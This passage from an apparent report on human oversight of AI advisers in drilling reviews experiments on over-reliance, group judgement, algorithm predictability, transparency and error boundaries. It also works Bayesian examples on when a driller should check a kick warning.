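Experiments disagree on whether pooling experience makes groups better than individuals at judging AI advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used for this purpose. Participants first practised alone, learning after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. Then 93 people continued alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed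 each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

| Result | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, but their effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had relied on it at the same rates, groups would have been right about 72 per cent of the time and individuals about 61 per cent. But groups would still have accepted more of the wrong outputs, which on a rig include missed kicks.

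Discussion did not measurably improve people's understanding of the AI either. Chiang and colleagues asked participants how strongly each feature of a defendant, such as age or past crimes, influenced the AI's predictions, and correlated their answers with the actual influence. The correlation averaged 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, where 1 would be a perfect match, so neither had much idea of what the predictions depended on.

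In the chat logs, many conversations began with the AI's prediction, and some groups used it to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups followed the AI so often. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Others used the discussion to challenge the AI. One person who disagreed with a prediction reminded the group that the machine had been wrong on many practice cases. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the AI.

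Natali, Marconi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with logic puzzles in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026). A simulated AI answered 13 of 19 puzzles correctly (68 per cent), including the first nine, to build trust. Students working alone with the AI got 69 per cent right. Teams of four that saw the AI's answer before discussing the puzzle got 79 per cent, and teams that discussed it first got 75 per cent. Teams were also less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. But there were only 46 students and six teams, and the teams' advantage over the AI's score was not statistically significant.

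The difference between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A person who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody in a chatroom can prove that a defendant will reoffend. A kick warning falls somewhere in between, because the crew can do a flow check, which is better evidence than the most confident person's opinion.

Control rooms often have a second person watching. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes teams that supervise complex processes under time pressure in air traffic, nuclear and military control centres, where operators affect what their colleagues perceive and do. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues expect a person and an AI working together to overlook less, as when two people check the same thing (the "four-eyes principle").

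An older experiment gives reason to doubt that two people check an automated aid better than one. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had failed to announce, and to follow its directives when other instruments contradicted them. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the responsibility. If the driller and the assistant each assume that the other is watching the pits, the second person adds little.

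There is little evidence on real operating crews that use AI. The participants in these comparisons were online workers and students, and most groups had never worked together before. Roberts and colleagues studied experienced drilling staff, but not their use of AI. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI. The largest category was not tied to any one industry, and the other large ones included gaming, aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare. The review calls for studies that follow teams over time in their real working context. For now, the case for using handovers and debriefings to teach crews about an AI adviser rests mostly on reasoning and on what works for other kinds of information.

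### When a team agrees on a false belief

The value of extra people depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose a driller, an assistant driller and a supervisor all see the adviser's output, and each misses 20 per cent of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same bad output is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000.

Now suppose all their misses come from one shared false belief, such as "the adviser never misses a kick while the pumps are running". All three then miss the same 200 bad outputs, or 20 per cent, so the second and third people add no protection.

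Real teams probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the false belief hides 100 of the 1,000 bad outputs from everyone, and each person independently misses another 100 of the remaining 900. Each person still misses 20 per cent. All three miss about 101 of the same outputs, 100 of them because of the belief, so more careful monitoring would barely reduce that number. But if one of the three did not hold the belief, and independently missed only one bad output in nine, the number would drop to about 12.

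These figures also depend on one person's objection being enough to trigger a check. If the team went by majority vote instead, a bad output would get through whenever at least two of the three missed it. Even with independent misses, that would happen 10.4 per cent of the time, 13 times as often as when one objection is enough. Acting on every objection requires more flow checks, however.

At Macondo, once the supervisors had accepted the "bladder effect", having more than one of them on the rig gave little protection.

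A crew can try to keep its members' judgements independent by having each person form a view before hearing from the others or seeing the AI's output. Natali and colleagues' results suggest this has a drawback. The teams that discussed the puzzles before seeing the AI's answer were less often misled by it but rejected more of its correct answers. Natali and colleagues suspect that these teams had already settled on a view, and they had only one minute to reconsider it.

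Another approach is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model. Their 120 groups again predicted reoffending, this time with an AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. The devil's advocate challenged the AI's prediction in some groups and the majority's opinion in others. It either asked questions only at the start or took part throughout.

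Only the version of the devil's advocate that challenged the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. Members of the groups that improved rated their own performance lower than members in any other condition did. They also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than members of groups with no devil's advocate did. A crew that judged the practice by how its discussions felt might well drop it.

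## How real and perceived complexity shape the model

Training and discussion have a limited effect if people find a system's behaviour hard to grasp. The amount of calculation inside a system is a poor guide to how well people can predict what it will do, although a driller probably does understand a fixed pit alarm better than a neural network.

### Computational and cognitive complexity

Computational complexity here means how much a system calculates, counting its inputs, steps and learned weights. Cognitive complexity is how hard its behaviour is for a person to grasp. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that only cognitive complexity matters for predicting what a system will do. A large language model that decides whether a social media post is about politics uses hundreds of billions of weights, yet anyone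 who reads the post will probably reach the same answer. An algorithm that ranks posts by the share of their punctuation that is commas needs only a count and a division, but few people who saw the ranking would work out the rule.

Even a formula on the screen can be hard to follow. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants guessed what price a formula would predict for New York apartments. The formula multiplied features such as floor area and number of bathrooms by fixed weights and added the results. It used either two features or eight, and some participants saw the weights while others saw only the predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature formula guessed best. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature formula, which takes more multiplication than most people can do in their heads, did worse than the other groups, including those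 who saw no weights.

### Three conditions for predicting an algorithm

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. They derive these conditions from how people build a mental model, which involves noticing what the system responds to, forming an idea of it and applying that idea to new cases.

- **Available:** the concept behind the output comes readily to mind. People looking at a ranked feed think of likes, but not of commas.
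- **Compact:** a person can hold the concept as a single idea. Likes, views and reposts can count as one idea because people already group them as "engagement". Ten unrelated dog breeds cannot.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the concept as the user would. A filter for toxic posts fails this condition if it makes many mistakes, or if the user disagrees with it about what is toxic.

Whether an algorithm meets them depends partly on the user. A physician may see a cluster of symptoms as one disorder where a layperson sees a list. Similarly, an experienced driller can treat rising pits, extra flow and falling pipe pressure as a single idea, a kick, while a trainee has to track three readings.

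The conditions suggest why one kick adviser might be more predictable than another of similar size. A network trained on labelled kicks is meant to detect kicks, a concept every driller has. An autoencoder reacts to unusual readings, but knowing that doesn't tell the driller which readings will set it off.

Part of the theory is nearly true by definition, because a person who has found the right concept and applies it exactly as the algorithm does must predict correctly. Experiments were needed to test whether people would find the concept, and how poor their predictions would be if they didn't.

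### The experiment with ranked posts

Popowski and colleagues registered their hypothesis in advance and recruited 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each of 25 ranking algorithms. Each participant saw political posts from Twitter/X, with some of the algorithm's high-ranked posts at the top and some of its very low-ranked posts at the bottom. Each post showed its date and its numbers of likes, views, replies and reposts. Participants received no description of the algorithm. They practised picking which of two new posts the algorithm ranked higher, with feedback after each choice, and then did the same task without feedback.

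Participants averaged 85 per cent on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent on the other 20. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They scored 79.6 per cent on the hardest of the five and 61.6 per cent on the easiest of the 20, so the two ranges did not overlap. The five included rankings by likes and by date, but also a deep learning model that scored toxicity and two rankings that used the language model GPT-4o.

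The paper's regression coefficients give a rough estimate for each combination of conditions. These estimates are for a typical participant, so they differ slightly from the raw averages.

| Conditions met | Example of an algorithm | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Most toxic first, as scored by a deep learning model | 89% |
| Compact and aligned | Most first-person pronouns first | 58% |
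| Available and aligned | Best or worst writing first, depending on the post's likes | 53% |
| Available and compact | Most likes first, with random errors added | 58% |
| Available only | A ratio of likes, reposts and views, with random errors added | 49% |
| Compact only | Most first-person pronouns first, with random errors added | 53% |
| Aligned only | A sum of three grammatical measures | 58% |
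| None | The same sum, with random errors added | 48% |

Meeting two conditions was hardly better than meeting one. However, the researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the failing algorithms were contrived. They also treated each condition as either met or unmet, though they accepted that real algorithms fall on a spectrum.

### What people did when a condition failed

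Participants had more trouble finding the right idea than applying it. Those who described the algorithm completely correctly then predicted it with 97.5 per cent accuracy, but only 11 per cent of all participants gave a description that strongly or completely matched. That share was 61 per cent for algorithms that met all three conditions and below 1 per cent for the rest.

People who couldn't find the rule usually assumed a familiar one. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44 per cent believed that engagement played a part, and 19 per cent wrongly believed that posting time did. About half of all participants settled on a single feature. Another 85 people, or 7 per cent, said they had no idea what the algorithm was doing.

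More than 50 people described adding features to their explanation after practice questions contradicted it. One began with posting time, then added replies, reposts and likes. They almost never said how the features combined, which made their explanations hard to use and hard to disprove. Similarly, a colleague could not test a driller's explanation that the adviser's false warnings have "something to do with the pumps, the temperature and the gas", even though the driller may sound well informed.

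Some wrong mental models worked well. One woman put the shorter post first and was right 87 per cent of the time, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Post length must have happened to correlate with that ratio in the posts she saw.

### From social media to the control room

The experiment tested whether people could predict an output, but an operator also has to judge whether the output is right. Popowski and colleagues warn that spotting errors has different requirements and often requires some understanding of a system's internals. Their results therefore can't show that a driller who can predict a warning also knows when to reject it.

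Alignment also has a drawback in advisory systems. An adviser that always agreed with the driller would be easy to predict but would add little, except that it never gets tired. It is most valuable when it detects a kick the driller has missed, and in those cases the two are applying the concept differently. Popowski and colleagues suggest addressing this by having the system differ from people's expectations consistently enough that they learn to expect the difference. Anthis and colleagues similarly propose that people can generalise from fewer observations when a tool behaves as they already expect, and otherwise need more experience or very noticeable behaviour.

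Participants also had about 20 minutes with an algorithm that never changed and chose between posts from opposite ends of its ranking, whereas operators use a system for months and deal with many borderline cases. Operators can also be told what the system does. Anyone told that the algorithm counted commas could presumably have predicted its choices, so an instructor may be able to supply an unavailable concept in one sentence. A system that combines several unrelated concepts is harder to teach. The percentages probably don't carry over to a control room, but a trainer can reasonably use the three conditions to work out why operators keep misreading a system.

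### What perceived complexity does to effort

Perceived complexity is how hard a system seems to its user. Boy and Bradshaw (2006), in *Perceived complexity versus internal complexity*, distinguish it from the complexity inside the system, using aviation as one example. Li and Wieringa, in *Experimental Study on Human Experience of Complexity in Supervision Control*, measured perceived complexity in a laboratory plant with up to five heat-exchange units. Six engineering students started up the plant and rated its complexity on a scale up to 100.

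The complexity ratings depended on how the units affected one another as well as on how many there were. Five separate units had an average rating of 39.7 and an average start-up time of 14.3 minutes, compared with 66.8 and 23.5 minutes for five strongly linked units. Two strongly linked units scored 38.3, the same as four separate ones. The study included only six students and concerned a plant with no AI, but it gives some reason to expect that an adviser will seem more complex on a rig where it interacts with other automation.

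When a system seems complex, a person may study it, stop trying to understand it, defer to it or avoid it. Researchers have measured some of these responses more than others, and mostly outside industry.

Spending more time studying explanations does not always help people predict what an AI will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people predicted the next move of an AI playing a combat game. For the group given two kinds of explanation together, the extra time taken at every decision was more than the sum of what each kind added alone. This group also predicted worst at three of the decisions, while people with no explanation predicted best. Some in the group had tried to account for everything they had seen, although the simple rule "it attacks the weakest enemy" gave the right answer at one of those decisions.

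In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to defer to an AI by weighing the effort of checking it against what they gain from checking. They asked 340 people to find the correct exit from mazes with suggestions from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. People accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, this path visibly ran through a wall. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where checking without it took the most work, but made no notable difference in the others.

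The task in this experiment was complex, and participants learned nothing about the AI's inner workings, so the results show only what happens when checking is laborious. A system might also seem complex for other reasons. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* that people's limited capacity to process information may lead them to accept AI suggestions blindly. On a rig, a quicker check might help. A driller who can confirm a warning from the flow trace in ten seconds has less reason to defer to the AI than one who has to stop the pumps for half an hour.

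The best measurement of avoidance found that people avoided the system that seemed too simple. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, had 509 online participants forecast demand for ten products, see an algorithm's forecast and then revise their own. Everyone saw the same advice. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − advice)

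Someone who forecasts 900, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 950 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, or 50 per cent.

| What people learned about the algorithm | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 49% |
| It averages the last ten periods | 6.4 | 36% |
| It is a neural network, with the calculations explained | 4.6 | 56% |

The people who understood the algorithm best used it least, and their average forecast error was 21 per cent higher than that of people who had no explanation. People who rated the algorithm as too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, but rating it as too complex made no significant difference. A driller who learns that an alarm only compares pit volume with a threshold might discount it in the same way, even if the threshold is good.

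The experiment is less informative about harmful deference. The advice was as good as any forecast could be, so following a neural network because it sounded impressive did no harm. Participants also didn't learn how accurate the advice was until the end, whereas operators see at least some of a system's mistakes.

None of these studies shows how often operators respond in each way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds that studies often fail to connect measures of reliance with people's engagement and skills and the difficulty of the task. Giving up on understanding is particularly hard to measure. The 7 per cent who had no idea how their posts were ranked may have stopped trying, or may have tried hard and failed.

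### Ship navigators and autonomous collision avoidance

Ship navigators resemble drillers much more than online volunteers do. An autonomous collision-avoidance system detects other vessels, predicts where they are going and plans a course around them. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes people supervising such ships remotely and taking over when necessary.

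Koen van de Merwe of DNV, a risk-assurance company, points out in *AI is not worth the investment if people cannot use it* that overseeing a complex AI system is itself a complex task. Ships sometimes have to agree on a solution instead of strictly following the rules, and the collision regulations call for "good seamanship", which is hard to specify in software. Navigators know that concept well, but they can't assume the system will apply it as they would. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, the concept is available but may not be aligned.

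His dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, examined whether showing supervisors what the system is doing and why helps them. He first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, and held workshops with five to develop displays that arranged the system's decisions, planned actions and reasoning in layers. He then ran an experiment with 34 navigators, varying how much information the system showed and how complex the traffic was.

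Disclosure affected the navigators' task performance and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening around the ship and what would happen next. It did not affect their mental workload. The dissertation concludes that this kind of transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. Its summary does not separate the results for simple and complex traffic, so it does not show whether disclosure helps most when the sea is crowded.

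The workload result is encouraging, because the people who received every explanation in the combat game had struggled with the amount of information. Perhaps the navigators coped better because the display contained what their colleagues had said they needed. But an experiment with 34 people could also miss a modest increase in workload. The navigators saw what the system planned to do in their current situation, not how its algorithm worked, and a supervisor can compare that plan with the traffic.

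van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies of transparency in safety-critical work and found an overall benefit that varied with the task and the type of system. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* found a similar split in three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear plant simulators. Making the automation's activity visible helped when it controlled individual components of the plant. The benefit did not reappear when the automation carried out whole procedures, a role in which there is more for the crew to follow.

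## How an operator uses the model to judge an output

Navigators can compare a planned course with the traffic, but a driller has only the kick adviser's warning or silence, and has to decide whether to believe it. That decision draws on knowledge of both the well and the adviser. It helps to separate the two, because training on the adviser doesn't teach drillers about the well.

### The steps of a credibility judgement

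Taken slowly, the judgement has five steps.

| Step | What the driller asks | Knowledge of the AI it needs | Knowledge of the process it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an expectation | What should the well be doing now? | None | The formation, the depth, the current operation |
| Compare the output with it | Does this warning, or this silence, fit? | What a warning and a silence mean | What normal variation looks like |
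| Check the inputs | Are the readings behind the output sound? | Which sensors feed the adviser | Whether they work, and what else could have moved them |
| Look for a known failure condition | Does the adviser tend to be wrong in this situation? | Which situations those are | Whether the rig is in one of them |
| Accept, check or reject | What would each mistake cost? | How often such an output is right | The cost of a flow check, a shut-in and a missed kick |

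Suppose the crew stops the pumps to add a length of pipe, and two minutes later a warning appears. On this rig, the driller expects mud to keep flowing for about four minutes after the pumps stop. The sensors look healthy, and nobody is moving mud between tanks. The driller also remembers from training that the adviser sometimes mistakes residual flow for a kick. It is sensible to wait another two minutes to see whether the flow dies away. If the well is still flowing six minutes after the pumps stopped, residual flow no longer explains it.

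Everything in the third column is part of a general understanding. The fourth column is at least as demanding, and no AI supplier can fill it in.

Operators may not think in this order, or in steps at all. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) raises the possibility that people learn to work with an AI system by trial and error, without reasoning about its abilities. Some operators probably stop at the comparison. According to *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), older research on automation suggests that operators who disagree with a system commonly ignore it and rely on their own judgement. They then lose the system's help in the cases where it is better than they are, and the chance to learn which cases those are.

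### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds of a kick after the evidence = odds before × (how often the evidence appears in a kick / how often it appears without one)

Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 per cent of drilling periods contain a kick, and that the adviser warns in 90 per cent of those periods and in 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain a kick, and the adviser warns in 90 of them. It also gives 495 false warnings in the other 9,900. So 90 of the 585 warnings, or about 15 per cent, are correct. The formula gives the same answer, because odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by 90/5 become 18 to 99.

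Now a crew member watching the return line reports that mud is coming back unusually fast. If people see this ten times as often in a kick as in normal drilling, and the report is independent of the warning, the odds of a kick become 180 to 99, or a chance of about 65 per cent. The driller can understand the significance of the report without knowing anything about AI.

Suppose instead that the warning comes just after a pump restart, when the adviser gives false warnings in 30 per cent of normal periods. If kicks are as common after a restart as at other times, the warning multiplies the odds of a kick by only 90/30, or 3, and is right about 3 per cent of the time.

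The same method works for silence, which operators see far more often than warnings:

| What the driller knows | Chance of a kick |
|---|---|
| Warning in ordinary conditions | 15% |
| Warning, plus the crew member's report | 65% |
| Warning just after a pump restart | 3% |
| Warning just after a restart, plus the report | 23% |
| No warning in ordinary conditions | 0.1% |
| No warning, but the crew member's report | 1.1% |
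| No warning during an operation in which the adviser detects only 30% of kicks | 0.7% |

These calculations use the adviser's detection and false alarm rates, not its algorithm. Somebody has to measure those rates by testing the adviser on recorded wells or by keeping a log on the rig. The rates hold only while the well resembles the ones in the test.

In the cabin, a driller can rely on a rough ordering of the evidence rather than multiply odds. A warning alone is probably false, but not if a second sign from elsewhere supports it, and a warning just after a restart is weak evidence.

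### When a check is worth its cost

A warning that is wrong 97 times in 100 sounds like one to ignore. Whether the driller should ignore it depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. In their study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use the standard rule for such decisions, which is to act when the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. As a probability, the threshold for acting is

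cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If an unnecessary flow check takes half an hour and a missed kick loses 11.2 days (about 269 hours), as the North Sea kick did, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a kick is above 0.5 / (0.5 + 269), or roughly 0.2 per cent. After a pump restart, the chance that a warning is right is 3 per cent, about 16 times that threshold, so the driller should check.

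This conclusion holds even if the invented figures are quite inaccurate. If kicks were ten times rarer, a warning after a restart would be right only 0.3 per cent of the time, still above the threshold. If a flow check caught only half of all kicks, the threshold would roughly double to 0.4 per cent, and the original 3 per cent would still be well above it.

An imperfect check still changes what the driller should believe. Suppose the chance of a kick is 65 per cent, and the driller runs a flow check that always comes back clean in a normal well but misses half of all kicks. After a clean result, the chance falls only to about 48 per cent. The driller who twice saw no flow while his pits kept gaining mud was in this position at midnight.

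Responses that would waste more time if unnecessary need stronger evidence. If an unnecessary shut-in took a full day, again an invented figure, the threshold for shutting in would be 24 / (24 + 269), or about 8 per cent. A warning after a restart would then justify a flow check but not an immediate shut-in. A warning together with the crew member's report would put the probability at 65 per cent, and the driller could reasonably shut in first and investigate later.

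When checking costs this little, knowing the adviser's weaknesses changes fewer decisions than one might expect. For every warning in the table, the chance of a kick is far above the 0.2 per cent threshold for checking. A driller who checked every warning without knowing about the problem with pump restarts would therefore make the same choice as one who knew about it. The knowledge starts to matter when the response is expensive, and it matters most when there is no warning. Without a warning, the chance of a kick in ordinary conditions is 0.1 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the driller can drill on. In an operation where the adviser misses most kicks, the chance is 0.7 per cent and the driller should check, even though the screen looks the same as it does in ordinary conditions.

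A blowout would do much more harm than losing 11.2 days, and would lower the threshold, perhaps so far that even ordinary silence would not be reassuring.

### The error boundary

The driller has to know that a failure condition exists to allow for it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) defines a system's error boundary as a function that indicates, for each input, whether the system's output is correct. The paper distinguishes this from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from those that get another. The adviser's decision boundary separates warnings from silences, while its error boundary separates true warnings and justified silences from false warnings and missed kicks.

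Bansal and colleagues used an online game to find out which error boundaries people can learn. Objects that differed in features such as shape, colour and size moved along a production line, and an AI system named Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so expertise didn't help, and players could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. By the same cost formula, pressing the button is better when the chance of an error exceeds 4 / (4 + 16), or 20 per cent.

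One player's record shows how they gradually learned that Marvin was wrong on small circles. After an early loss, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The player then learned to override those too, but made a mistake on another small red circle before treating all small circles alike. Most of the mistakes came before round 45. For a long time, the player's idea of when Marvin was wrong was too narrow, though it would have been too broad if the player had distrusted Marvin on every small object.

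The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results probably flatter the average player. They varied three things:

- **Simplicity.** Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two unrelated kinds, such as red squares and small circles. Adding a feature to a single condition did not hurt. Scores rose, because the errors then affected fewer objects.
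- **Number of features.** Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible explanations to sort through.
- **Consistency.** When Marvin failed on 100, 85 or 70 per cent of the objects in the condition and never outside it, players improved with practice, though less reliably as the errors became less consistent. When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects inside the condition and 15 per cent of those outside it, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50 per cent.

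The payments may explain part of the last result. When Marvin made errors both inside and outside the condition, accepting its advice outside the condition earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1), compared with 4 cents in the error-free version, so players had less to gain from working out where Marvin was fairly dependable.

These results suggest that "unreliable just after a pump restart" is among the easiest weaknesses for a driller to learn, provided the kick adviser is dependable the rest of the time. Training can state the pattern outright, so the driller doesn't have to work it out from examples. The adviser's limits don't have to resemble a person's. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, whose abilities are nothing like a human's. People rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect.

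Errors can also look random to the user when they are not. Bansal and colleagues note that the user and the AI may have different information, so cases that differ for the AI can look identical to the user. If the adviser's false warnings depended on mud temperature and the driller's screen did not show it, the driller would see no pattern in them. Adding that reading to the display might let the driller learn when to expect false warnings, without any explanation of the algorithm.

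Bansal and colleagues also suggest that developers may get better results from a slightly less accurate system that fails more predictably, once a person is involved. They cite their earlier finding that an update that makes the AI more accurate can still worsen the combined performance of the person and the AI if it introduces errors in cases where users have learned to trust the AI.

Players in the game learned the result after every choice, which is very helpful feedback that a rig doesn't provide. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people who got such feedback with people who didn't. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed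 a model with a helpful record 67 per cent of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, a model that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and one that had always been right did no better, at 38 per cent.

Steyvers and Kumar are more optimistic. They cite studies in which people adjusted their reliance without any feedback, by judging the AI on cases where they were confident of their own answer. The questions may account for the difference. Jones and colleagues chose misleading ones, on which a separate group of 90 students got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, with an average confidence of 64 per cent. People this overconfident can't reliably judge an adviser against their own answers. A driller who knows for certain that the pits rose because of a mud transfer can learn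 something about the adviser each time it warns during a transfer, but only about how it handles cases the driller could have settled alone.

Feedback also seems to affect whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) is a meta-analysis of synergy, the advantage of a person working with AI over whichever of the two does better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did about 0.3 better, but the margin of error included zero, and the estimate came from only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations alone.

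### Signs that share a source

The 65 per cent in the worked example assumed that the crew member's report was independent of the warning. Suppose the driller instead sees the flow-out trace rising and counts that as the second sign. The adviser uses the sensor that produces the trace. If a fault in that sensor caused the warning, the trace would be rising whether or not there was a kick.

The driller therefore needs to compare how often the sign appears in real kicks with how often it appears in false warnings, rather than in normal drilling generally. Suppose a rising trace appears in 80 per cent of kicks and 8 per cent of normal periods, which is the tenfold ratio from before, but in 40 per cent of false warnings. The trace then only doubles the odds, and the chance of a kick is 27 per cent. If it appears in 80 per cent of false warnings, the trace doesn't change the odds, and the chance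 stays at 15 per cent, while a driller using the tenfold ratio believes it is 65 per cent.

Separate sensors do not guarantee independence either. Ballooning can both set off the adviser and draw the attention of the person at the return line. The warning and the report may then be wrong for the same reason, and the 23 or 65 per cent in the table would be too high.

Professionals make this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They scored the estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. Yet seeing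 the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though it moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of disease but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects offset each other.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule to the estimates:

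log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the strength of the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the model that fitted best, *b* was smaller than *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any resulting change in decision is an improvement. Treating the prediction as independent counts the same evidence twice, which can move the radiologist past the right answer.

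The radiologists were trained fairly thoroughly. The researchers explained how the algorithm had been developed and how well it performed, showed them 50 examples and made them pass a comprehension test. They also told the radiologists that the algorithm used only the X-ray, which should have stopped them double-counting. The radiologists therefore had something close to a general-level understanding. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists had a wrong mental model of the AI or reasoned badly from a right one. Either way, a driller who can list the adviser's inputs in a classroom may not think of the list when a trace and a warning agree. Having drillers practise asking "does this come from the same sensor?" on recorded cases seems more promising than giving them a longer list.

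The clinical history, which the AI had never seen, did improve performance, reducing the distance from the specialists' opinion by 4 per cent. More generally, Steyvers and Kumar describe how combining a person's judgement with an AI's can beat either alone, even when one is clearly less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy is not too wide and their errors are not too closely related. A driller's most useful contribution is information that the adviser's sensors do not pick up.

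### Outputs that shape the expectation

In the table of steps, the operator forms an expectation before seeing the output, but on a screen the output often comes first. It can then act as an anchor, a piece of information that pulls later estimates towards itself. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after the background information for an estimate. On average, their estimates moved 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68 per cent when it came afterwards.

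In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's output influences specialists. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

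A weight near one half is not in itself a bias, because two independent estimates of similar quality deserve roughly equal weight, and the experts' average error did fall with the AI's help. It is more worrying that the AI's estimates still influenced theirs when the AI's were poor, although less strongly. Accuracy matters most around 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. An expert who would have said 20 per cent may settle near 30 after seeing the AI's estimate of 40, and so cross that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, a wrong AI estimate accompanied a change from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. In 29, the AI corrected an expert's mistake. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

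An AI's output can displace a person's own expectation even when the person could easily have formed a good one. In three experiments by Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 2026), participants played clinicians and classified invented tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. People could do this well without help, but many followed the AI even on one recognisable kind of sample that it consistently got wrong. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time reduced this more than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time. But in the third experiment, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

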